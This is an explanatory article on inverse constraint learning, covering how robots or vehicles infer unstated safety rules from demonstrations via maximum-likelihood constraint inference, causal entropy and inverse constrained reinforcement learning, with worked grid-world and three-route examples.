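# Inferring Safety Constraints from Demonstrations

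## What does it mean to infer a safety constraint from demonstrations?

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is the problem of working out an unstated rule from the behaviour of someone who follows it. The learner, typically a program that will later control a robot or a vehicle, starts with a description of a task's objective and recordings of a person or an automatic controller doing the task safely. Where the recorded behaviour achieves less than the objective would allow, the learner searches for a prohibition that would explain the shortfall. It produces an explicit constraint, which is a set of situations or actions to avoid. The field lies between machine learning and control engineering, and most of its methods date from 2018 or later. Its papers usually call the recorded person or controller "the expert", but "demonstrator" is a safer term because how expert the person really is matters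 a good deal.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion occupies it, so the demonstrator, who knows this, takes the upper bridge. The learner trains in a simulator that has no lion. If it learns from the reward alone, it will choose the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion will eat it. But if it compares the demonstration with the reward, it can notice that the demonstrator took a longer route than necessary and conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, even without knowing about the lion.

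### Rewards, costs and the budget

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions earn reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. A state $s$ is the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position on the map, and an action $a$ is something it can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for each state-action pair. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in every state. The ordinary problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

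A constrained Markov decision process adds two things, a cost $c(s,a)$ that is never negative and a budget $\alpha$. The agent now has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \alpha .$$

In words: earn as much reward as possible on average, while keeping the average total cost at or below $\alpha$.

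The size of the budget $\alpha$ determines whether the constraint is soft or hard. Suppose that crossing the lion's bridge costs 1, everything else costs 0, and there is no discounting. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy may cross the lion's bridge in one run out of ten and still be within budget, so the constraint is soft. With $\alpha = 0$, the average total cost must be zero. Because no individual cost can be negative, every cost must then be zero in every run that has any chance of happening. The policy must therefore give probability zero to every state-action pair with a positive cost. Those pairs make up the constraint set, and the constraint is hard, meaning that the agent must never break it.

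Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, because safety rules and physical limits are often hard. In training, however, they use a very small positive budget. The neural network that represents the constraint assigns every action some positive cost, so no policy could satisfy a budget of zero.

### From an unknown reward to an unknown prohibition

These are all forward problems, in which someone supplies the reward and the rule, and an algorithm finds the behaviour. Inverse problems start from the behaviour. The older one is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The engineer Rudolf Kalman had asked much the same question in 1964, when he asked what the law controlling a given system was designed to optimise.

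Too many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the most extreme case, a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including the demonstrator's, so it fits any behaviour but can't be used to predict any. Ng and Russell chose, among all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic narrows the choice but may still pick the wrong reward. In the bridge example, a learner could infer a liking for the upper crossing, or a dislike of the lower one of almost any strength above some minimum.

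In inverse constraint learning, the learner receives a nominal reward and must infer the hidden rule from demonstrations. The nominal reward encodes the task objective, such as reaching the goal quickly, but not the rule. The learner often also receives a nominal model, which describes the environment without the rule (for example, two bridges but no lion). Because the reward is fixed in advance, the learner can no longer explain the demonstrations with an all-zero reward.

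This division of labour makes sense if objectives are easier to write down than prohibitions, and there is a fair case that they are. Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks have the form "do this, but without doing those other things", and that the "do this" part is often simple to encode. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot. Someone who asks it to make toast is unlikely to think to add that it should not break the plates. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the example of tailgating, which good drivers avoid without being able to define it formally. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) points out that a safe distance when merging onto a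 motorway depends on speed, traffic and weather, so no single number works in every case.

Fixing the reward still leaves some ambiguity about the constraint. The demonstrator's detour is consistent with a ban on the lion's entire bridge, on just one plank of it, or on the whole southern half of the map.

### The inference and what it assumes

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) states the central step in its strictest form. It follows control engineering in treating the objective as a cost to minimise, so a lower cost means a higher reward. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, then every lower-cost trajectory that the system could have carried out between the same start and goal must break some unknown rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

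The conclusion applies to the trajectory as a whole. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and look for a way to label them so that every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and at least one cell is unsafe on each path that scores better on the demonstrator's objective. The second condition requires only one unsafe cell because the unused shortcut shows that something along the lower route is forbidden, without showing where. Any cells that the shortcut shares with a demonstrated path must be safe, and further demonstrations can show that more of its cells are safe.

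The step from "unused" to "forbidden" depends on four premises:

1. The learner knows the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing.
2. The demonstrator really was pursuing it, and with some competence.
3. The demonstrator obeyed the constraint.
4. The better option was available to the demonstrator.

A learner that has the reward wrong can mistake a preference for a constraint. Someone who likes the view from the upper bridge leaves the same recording as someone who knows about the lion. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function for this reason. When a constraint is just another penalty in the objective, an observer cannot tell whether a movement avoided the penalty or served the task. The assumption remains standard. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) assumes that the learner can observe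 rewards but not costs. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) takes the reward as known in its main problem and leaves the unknown reward to an appendix.

An unused good option suggests a constraint only if the demonstrator is competent, since an aimless demonstrator would also leave most good options unused. Methods differ in how much competence they require. Chou and colleagues allow the demonstrator to exceed the lowest possible cost by a fixed fraction. Zhang and colleagues require local optimality, which means roughly that no small permitted change to the trajectory would improve it.

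The other half of the inference, the label "safe", relies on the assumption that the demonstrator obeyed the constraint. If so, whatever the demonstrator did must be allowed, and no candidate constraint can forbid it. Scobee and Sastry's method therefore discards any constraint that conflicts with even one demonstration. A single reckless dash across the lower bridge would mark every point along it as safe, no matter how many other recordings showed people going round.

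Availability is the easiest premise to overlook. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because they didn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues call the set of things a person could have done the choice set, and they tested what happens when a robot is wrong about it. In one simulation, the human considers only routes that end at the goal, so they overlook a route that avoids all the lava but ends elsewhere, and instead demonstrate a long route that touches lava. The robot assumes the human considered the lava-free route and rejected it, so it badly misjudges what the human wants.

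Their subject is reward inference, but much the same error occurs in constraint inference. If the walker skipped the lower bridge only because they never saw it, the learner infers a spurious constraint, which is a ban on something that was in fact acceptable.

A subtler version of the problem appears in Scobee and Sastry's example of a car. A general model of driving might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates harder than 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. Scobee and Sastry count both limits as constraints, which is reasonable for describing how that car behaves. It is more of a problem for safety, because the speed limit applies to other cars too but the acceleration limit comes from this car's engine, and the recordings don't show which limit is which.

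### Why not simply copy the demonstrator?

A learner could imitate the demonstrator without inferring the rule. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Liu and colleagues explain that errors cascade under this method, because a small error takes the agent to a state the demonstrator never visited, where its next error is likely to be larger. A cloned policy is also hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics. And a clone of the person on the upper bridge is of little help once the goal moves, because it has learned the person's route but not the reason for it.

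An explicit constraint can in principle do better, partly because people can inspect it. An engineer looking at a map of banned cells may spot a missing hazard or a ban that makes no sense. Inspection is much harder when the constraint is a neural network, although one can still query the network state by state. A constraint can also serve as a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would break the rule. Yang and Sibai build such a filter from a learned constraint using a control barrier function, a mathematical tool for keeping a system inside a safe set.

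The third attraction is that an inferred constraint can be reused with other agents. Anwar and colleagues inferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which was rewarded for moving away from its starting point but forbidden from entering one side of the space. They then imposed the constraint on two other agents, a simple point-like robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. Both reached the level of an expert. Constraints from two comparison methods did not transfer. One method was a plain classifier that separated demonstrated from unconstrained behaviour, and the other was an adaptation of GAIL, a well-known imitation method. Agents under these constraints broke no rules, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rules, apparently because the constraints banned far too much.

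The GAIL variant had matched the paper's own method on the original robot, so this result shows that a constraint can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on the task where it was learned and still be much too broad. The problem shows up only when the task changes. Counting violations doesn't reveal it either, because an agent that is allowed to do almost nothing breaks very few rules.

### How the problem took shape

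Roboticists had inferred particular kinds of constraint before 2018, such as geometric limits on a robot's movement. Chou and colleagues posed the more general problem of recovering an unknown constraint shared by several tasks. Their procedure finds a constraint consistent with the data. Scobee and Sastry objected that many constraints may be consistent with the data, and that the procedure has no principled way to identify the most likely one.

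The method for ranking them came from inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey introduced the maximum-entropy model in 2008 to explain real driving and navigation data, which are noisy and imperfect. The model assumes that the demonstrator usually does well but is not a perfect optimiser. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better trajectories are more likely but never certain. A rationality parameter, $\beta$, multiplies the reward and sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better options. When $\beta$ is zero, behaviour is random, and as $\beta$ grows, behaviour approaches perfect optimisation.

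How strongly a detour suggests a ban depends on $\beta$. Suppose there are only two routes, the lower worth 10 and the upper worth 9. With $\beta = 1$, a demonstrator free to use either would take the upper route about 27% of the time, so one detour is weak evidence of a ban. With $\beta = 5$, they would take it less than 1% of the time, so even a single detour suggests a ban. Repeated detours can make up for a low $\beta$. If both bridges were open, ten independent detours in a row at $\beta = 1$ would have a probability of about two in a million. Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into a method that searches for the constraint under which the observed demonstrations are most probable.

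Later methods still infer the constraint from what a rule-following demonstrator did not do, but they work under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues sort them into two families. Constrained inverse optimal control uses the mathematical conditions that any optimal trajectory must satisfy. It needs few demonstrations but normally requires known, smooth dynamics. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and revising the constraint. It can handle unknown dynamics but usually needs extensive trial runs, some of them unsafe. Zhang and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, tries to combine the benefits of both by learning the dynamics from the safe demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) introduces an algorithm that picks the start and goal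 states for which a new demonstration would be most informative. It recovered constraints more accurately than requesting demonstrations at random.

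## How does maximum-likelihood inference decide what was forbidden?

Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood constraint inference applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions, where the learner has a complete model of what each action does. Its central rule follows from the maximum-entropy model.

### The best ban removes the most probability

In the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ has probability

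$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z}\ \text{ if } \tau \text{ is feasible, and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z=\sum_{\text{feasible }\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')} .$$

The partition function $Z$ adds up the exponentials over all feasible trajectories up to some maximum length. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Now forbid a set $X$ of state-action pairs. Any trajectory that contains one of these pairs becomes infeasible, and its probability drops to zero. The other trajectories keep their rewards. The constraint therefore changes only two things, which trajectories are feasible and the value of $Z$, which becomes the smaller sum $Z(X)$. If the $N$ demonstrations are independent of each other, their joint probability is

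$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid X)=\frac{1}{Z(X)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}$$

as long as $X$ rules out none of them. If it rules out even one, the joint probability is zero.

The goal is to find the probability of a constraint given the demonstrations, which is the reverse of the likelihood. Bayes' rule connects the two through a prior, which is how plausible each constraint was before anyone saw any data. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, so the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable is also the most probable constraint. Under this prior, a ban on one cell of a map and a ban on half the map start out equally plausible.

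The product of exponentials is the same for every constraint that allows all the demonstrations. Only $Z(X)$ differs, so the best constraint is the one that makes $Z(X)$ smallest. Let $p$ be the total probability, before the constraint is added, of the trajectories it would eliminate. Then $Z(X)=(1-p)Z$, and the probability of each demonstration is multiplied by $1/(1-p)$. The best constraint is therefore the one with the largest $p$ among those that allow every demonstration. This means a constraint is a good explanation if a demonstrator who was free to violate it would very probably have done so.

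### Three routes

Suppose there are three routes to a goal. Route A has a reward of −2, route B −3 and route C −4, and $\beta$ is 1. All ten demonstrations use B. The exponentials of the three rewards are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018, which add up to 0.203. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the first column of probabilities.

| | Nothing banned | A banned | A and C banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of route A | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
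| Probability of route B | 0.245 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Probability of route C | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Probability of ten runs on B | 0.0000008 | 0.044 | 1 |
| Divergence from the data | 1.408 | 0.313 | 0 |

The last row is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's predictions are from the observed frequencies, which is zero when they match. Because every demonstration uses B, the divergence here is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability of B.

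Banning A removes 0.665 of the probability and triples the probability of B. Banning C would only raise B from 0.245 to 0.269. So the method infers a ban on A first. This matches common sense, since A was the best route and nobody took it.

The second ban is more questionable. Route C is worse than B, so a perfect optimiser would never take it, even if it were open. The demonstrations therefore leave C's status unknown under the strict logic of Chou and colleagues, where only a better-scoring alternative can reveal a prohibition. The maximum-entropy demonstrator makes mistakes, however, and would take C about 27% of the time if A were closed and C were open. Ten runs in a row on B would then have a probability of about 4%, which is some evidence that C was forbidden. But likelihood alone would favour banning C even after a single run on B, which is almost no evidence.

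Here a higher $\beta$ weakens the case for a ban on C, the worse route, because a more careful demonstrator would hardly ever take it even if it were allowed. A higher $\beta$ had the opposite effect in the bridge example, where the suspected ban was on the better route.

### Why likelihood alone bans everything unseen

In any environment, each feasible trajectory adds to $Z$, so eliminating one that nobody demonstrated always makes the demonstrations more probable. If the learner may choose any set of state-action pairs, the best-scoring set is therefore always every pair that never appears in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry call this the trivial solution. An agent under this constraint could do only what the demonstrator had done in each state, so learning an explicit constraint would lose most of its advantage over plain copying.

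They discuss three ways to avoid it. One is to restrict the candidates to a library of plausible constraints drawn up from knowledge of the system. Another is to subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint, which Liu and colleagues include when they restate the method's objective. With a size penalty, finding the best combination means searching a huge space. A grid of 81 cells with eight possible moves allows more than $10^{26}$ combinations of bans on single cells and single moves.

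Scobee and Sastry start with no constraints, add one small constraint at a time, and stop before the list grows too long.

### States, actions and features

The small bans come in three kinds. A state constraint forbids one state, whatever the agent does there, and an action constraint forbids one action, wherever the agent is. In the previous section's car example, the speed limit is a set of state constraints, and the weak engine is a set of action constraints.

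A feature constraint forbids every state-action pair with some property, such as driving on wet ground. It can cover many scattered places, including some that no demonstrator came near. In *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee (2020) points out that a feature constraint can also carry over to new regions that share the property.

Scobee and Sastry compare the three kinds of constraint by treating every state and every action as its own feature. A trajectory either touches the feature "being in cell 14" or doesn't, just as it does with "driving on wet ground". Every candidate can then be scored on the same scale, by the share $p$ of expected trajectories that touch it.

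Bans can leave a state with no permitted actions, so an agent that enters it cannot continue without breaking the constraint. The algorithm therefore also forbids any action that is certain to lead there. This may leave other states without permitted actions, so the algorithm repeats the check until it finds no more actions to forbid.

### Counting the trajectories that touch a feature

Even a small grid has far too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm calculates $p$ with two passes through time. The backward pass computes a time-dependent policy $\pi_t(a\mid s)$, which describes how a noisy demonstrator would act under the current model. The forward pass then uses this policy to calculate how probability spreads from the starting state.

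Ziebart and colleagues already had a forward pass, but it calculates the average number of times a trajectory touches a feature, which can be misleading here. Suppose 10% of trajectories enter one cell and each spend five time steps there, while 40% cross another cell once. The first cell averages 0.5 visits and the second 0.4, but banning the second would eliminate four times as many trajectories.

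Scobee and Sastry's version counts each trajectory once. For every state $s$ and time $t$ it stores $D_t(s)$, the probability that the agent is there, and $\Phi_t(s)$, the part of that probability that comes from trajectories that have already touched the feature. With $\phi(s,a)=1$ for pairs that have the feature and 0 for all others, the update is

$$\Phi_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\Big[\Phi_t(s)+\phi(s,a)\big(D_t(s)-\Phi_t(s)\big)\Big]\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

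The difference $D_t(s)-\Phi_t(s)$ is the probability of trajectories that have not yet touched the feature, and only this part can be newly counted. At the final time step, the sum of $\Phi$ over all states is $p$. One sweep does this calculation for every feature.

### Adding one ban at a time

In each round the algorithm discards the candidates that touch a demonstration, adds the remaining one with the largest $p$, and recalculates everything with the new ban in place. It recalculates because two bans may eliminate many of the same trajectories. If nearly every trajectory that crosses one cell also crosses the next, banning both eliminates few more trajectories than banning one.

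This is a version of a well-known puzzle, the maximum coverage problem. Given a collection of overlapping sets, the task is to pick a fixed number of them that together cover as much as possible. Here each set contains the trajectories that one ban would eliminate. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, but always taking the set that adds most comes with a guarantee. After $i$ picks, the greedy algorithm has eliminated at least

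$$1-\Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best possible combination of $i$ bans would eliminate. The guarantee is 100% for one ban, 75% for two and about 67% for six, and it never falls below 63%.

This guarantee is weaker for likelihood, which depends on the probability left over. Suppose the best pair of bans would eliminate 99% of the probability, making each demonstration 100 times more probable. A greedy pair that only just met its guarantee would eliminate about 74%, making each demonstration less than four times more probable. The guarantee also compares the greedy choice with the highest-scoring combination of bans, which may not be the real rule.

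### The stopping threshold

The algorithm stops when the best remaining ban would reduce the KL divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. Scobee and Sastry use the divergence because the raw probability of a dataset shrinks with every added demonstration, even when each demonstration is equally probable. A cut-off based on it would therefore mean different things for datasets of different sizes.

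A ban that eliminates a share $p$ of the currently expected trajectories reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$. A threshold of 0.1, the value that Scobee and Sastry chose, therefore accepts any ban that rules out no demonstration and would eliminate more than about 9.5% of expected trajectories. In the three-route example, banning A reduces the divergence by 1.095, and then banning C reduces it by another 0.313. A threshold of 0.1 accepts both bans, while a threshold of 0.5 accepts only the ban on A.

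This stopping rule does not depend on the amount of evidence. One run on B gives the same divergence as a thousand, so the algorithm makes the same decision about C in both cases, even though a thousand runs are far stronger evidence that C is closed.

More demonstrations do help in another way, because permitted things have more chances to appear, and the algorithm can't ban anything that appears even once. Suppose the algorithm has already found the real constraints, and 9.5% of trajectories pass through some permitted cell. The chance that every demonstration misses that cell is about 37% with ten demonstrations and less than 1 in 20,000 with a hundred.

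### What the grid world showed

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. The agent has to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and can move in eight directions. Its reward is minus the distance travelled. Actions in certain cells also produce one of two extra features, labelled green and blue. The true environment contains constraints of all three kinds, but the learner's nominal model contains none.

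In the main run, the learner received 100 demonstrations, sampled from a noisy demonstrator in the true environment, and used a threshold of 0.1. The six constraints it chose were all real: first a feature, then an action, then four states.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each setting. They measured the false positive rate, the share of selected constraints that were not real. Lower thresholds produced more false positives, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could match the data very closely even though many of them were false. The trivial solution reappears here, so a close fit to the demonstrations is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

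The method also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right of the start, so a demonstrator would rarely have wanted to make that move anyway. Its absence from 100 demonstrations was unsurprising under the nominal model, and banning it would have eliminated very little probability.

This omission does almost no harm in this task because the forbidden move is of little use here, which is also why the method missed it. It would matter if someone reused the constraint with a goal in the top-left corner, where the move would be useful and nothing would stop the agent from making it. Lowering the threshold might catch the missing ban but would also let in more spurious ones. Scobee and Sastry met the same trade-off again with recordings of people walking round an obstacle.

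### The same rule in 2026

Recent work has relaxed the method's assumptions more than it has changed how the method chooses a ban. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does not require the reward to be known or shared by all demonstrators. Its method, MOCI, assumes several types of demonstrator who want different things but obey the same hard constraints. It cycles through estimating which type produced each recording, adjusting each type's reward, and adding bans. To add bans, it uses the same greedy search, with a similar threshold, over the states that no demonstrator visited.

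In one test on a six-by-six grid, ten runs came from a demonstrator who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter the water. MOCI correctly banned the water tiles, but also some harmless tiles that neither demonstrator had happened to visit. Over 50 sets of simulated demonstrations, it found 95.5% of the forbidden states on average, and about 13% of its bans were false. Shah and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 2%, but this appears to be the share of permitted states that MOCI wrongly banned. Scobee and Sastry's false positive rate is the share of bans that are false, which would be about 13% here.

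Shah and colleagues also compared MOCI with the earlier maximum-likelihood method on a five-by-five grid. MOCI's mean squared error, roughly the share of cells it labelled wrongly, was 0.027, against 0.25 for the older method. Most of this improvement probably didn't come from modelling different types of demonstrator. In a control experiment that restricted MOCI to a single type, its error was still 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. The improvement perhaps came from learning the reward instead of taking it as given.

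Setting the threshold remains awkward, and Shah and colleagues call it arguably the most critical step. They tried values from 0.01 to 2, and the highest consistently gave the fewest false positives. But by the conversion above, which is exact for a single type of demonstrator, a threshold of 2 allows a ban only if it would eliminate more than 86% of expected trajectories. A ban on a narrow bridge that almost everyone would cross could meet that standard, but bans on most real hazards would not.

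### When actions have random outcomes

The formula $P(\tau)=e^{\beta R(\tau)}/Z$ treats the demonstrator as choosing a whole trajectory. As Scobee notes, people can do that only when every action has one certain result. On an icy road, for example, a driver chooses how to steer, but where the car goes depends partly on chance.

The obvious way to extend the formula is to multiply each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example to show what goes wrong. An agent can take a slow, certain path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100.

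With $\beta=1$ and no discounting, the slow path then has weight $e^{1}$, the lucky shortcut $\tfrac12 e^{1}$ and the unlucky shortcut $\tfrac12 e^{-100}$. After normalising, the model assigns a probability of about two-thirds to the slow path, one-third to the lucky shortcut and almost zero to the unlucky shortcut. No agent could produce these frequencies, because half of all attempts at the shortcut end badly.

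Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to how the formula values a risky action. It takes the logarithm of the average exponential, so one very good outcome can outweigh a likely disaster. The shortcut gets a value of about 0.3, although its average reward is −49.5. In effect, the agent is treated as if it could influence its own luck for a small penalty. The remedy is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed and value each action by its ordinary average.

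This mistake leads to spurious constraints. A learner that predicts a third of all runs will use the shortcut, but observes none, will infer a constraint against it. Banning the shortcut would reduce the divergence by about 0.4, well over a threshold of 0.1. But the demonstrator avoided the shortcut because it was a bad gamble under the nominal reward, which already included the −100.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limit. They suggest the formula may still be a good approximation when randomness has little effect on what the demonstrator does, and leave the full solution to later work.

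### Inferring constraints with causal entropy

That solution uses maximum causal entropy, a later version of the model that Ziebart developed. It describes the choice of each action, given only what has happened so far. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, apply it to constraints. With $\beta$ folded into the reward, the probability of a permitted action is

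$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)},\qquad Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\log\!\!\sum_{\text{permitted }a}\!\! e^{Q_t(s,a)} .$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing to act in the same noisy way, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is an average over the possible next states. In the shortcut example, $Q$ is −49.5 for the shortcut and 1 for the slow path, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will almost never take the shortcut, which is enough to explain why it is absent from the data.

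These equations also show why the original formula is exact when nothing is random, which Gleave and Toyer prove by multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory. Without randomness, each $Q$ contains the value $V$ of the next state, and the next factor subtracts the same $V$. Only the total reward and the value of the starting state remain, giving $e^{R(\tau)}/e^{V_0(s_0)}$, which is the old formula with $Z=e^{V_0(s_0)}$. When outcomes are random, $Q$ contains an average over several possible next states, but the trajectory continues from only one of them, so the terms no longer cancel.

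Randomness can also make a strict constraint too restrictive. If the agent might slip sideways at every step, a rule against any risk of entering a dangerous cell would forbid nearly every move beside it. McPherson and colleagues instead use chance constraints, which set a limit $\psi$ for each dangerous state on the probability that an action leads there at the next step. A limit of 0 forbids any risk, and a limit of 1 is no constraint.

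In the deterministic method, a single visit to a cell proves that the cell is permitted. With chance constraints, the evidence depends on how likely the chosen action was to lead there. A visit shows that the cell is permitted if the demonstrator steered straight at it, but not if they slipped into it by bad luck.

McPherson and colleagues set each limit as low as the demonstrated actions allow. They also impose a minimum, so that every state from which the agent could reach the dangerous one keeps at least one permitted action. In principle, this lets the learner estimate both which states were dangerous and how much risk the demonstrator accepted.

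The algorithm chooses the next ban much as before. For each candidate, it calculates $F=e^{V^{\text{new}}}/e^{V^{\text{old}}}$ at the starting state, where $V^{\text{new}}$ and $V^{\text{old}}$ are the values from the model with and without the extra ban. It picks the candidate with the lowest $F$, because $F$ is exactly $1-p$ in the deterministic case. One backward pass through time computes $F$ for all the candidates. McPherson and colleagues calculate that computation time grows with the number of states and actions at the same rate as in the deterministic method.

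The algorithm was tested on 100 simulated demonstrations in a slippery grid world. Each move went in the intended direction 90% of the time and otherwise in one of the other seven directions, so the chance of accidentally stepping into any particular neighbouring cell was about 1.4%. The limit $\psi$ was 0.25 for every state constraint, which easily separates accidental steps from deliberate ones. Because the experiment used this same limit for the true constraints and all the candidates, it did not test whether the method can estimate a demonstrator's tolerance for risk.

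The first five constraints the method selected were real. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while real constraints further out remained undiscovered. Likelihood gains had already levelled off after the fourth selection, so a cautious stopping rule might have avoided the false constraint only by also missing the fifth, which was real.

Both versions of the method still need a finite list of states and a known model of how actions lead from one to another. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to continuous motion by approximating it with a finite grid. In tests on simulated pendulums with two and four state dimensions, the extended method recovered constraints accurately, even when the demonstrations covered only a small part of the space. But the number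 of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 20 divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional pendulum needs 400 cells, a four-dimensional one needs 160,000, and a robot with twelve dimensions would need about four thousand trillion.

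## How does inverse constrained reinforcement learning handle continuous states and unknown dynamics?

Ant, the simulated four-legged robot from the transfer tests, has 113 state dimensions, far too many for a grid. Anwar and colleagues therefore replaced the list of candidate bans with a neural network that scores every state-action pair. The learner adjusts this network instead of adding bans one at a time. The method also handles unknown dynamics, meaning that the learner has no model of what each action does but can try actions, usually in a simulator, and record the results.

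### A classifier in place of the list

The network, with weights $\theta$, gives each state-action pair a score $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means "permitted" and a score near 0 means "forbidden". A trajectory's score, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings it close to zero.

This score replaces the yes-or-no test of feasibility in the maximum-entropy model. The average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations becomes

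$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta R(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big]-\log\int e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The integral is the partition function $Z$ again, now over a continuous space where nobody can calculate it. But training needs only the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the likelihood fastest. The reward of the demonstrations doesn't depend on $\theta$ and drops out. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\frac1Z\int e^{\beta R}\,\nabla_\theta\zeta_\theta\,d\tau$, and because $\nabla\zeta=\zeta\,\nabla\log\zeta$, the factor $e^{\beta R}\zeta_\theta/Z$ appears inside the integral. That factor is the probability of a trajectory under the current constraint, so the integral is an average over what a reward-seeking agent would do if the current constraint were the true one:

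$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)}_{\text{demonstrations}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{current constrained policy}} .$$

The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers the scores of what the current policy does. The terms cancel where the demonstrator and the policy behave alike. The learner needs no model of the dynamics because it can estimate the second term from sample runs.

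In the three-route example, suppose all the routes start with the same score. A free agent would take route A 66.5% of the time and C 9% of the time, while every demonstration uses B. The gradient with respect to the logarithm of each score is −0.665 for A, +0.755 for B and −0.090 for C. A's score falls about seven times as fast as C's, and the greedy algorithm also bans A first. Once A is nearly closed, the agent takes C 27% of the time, and C's score falls three times as fast as before.

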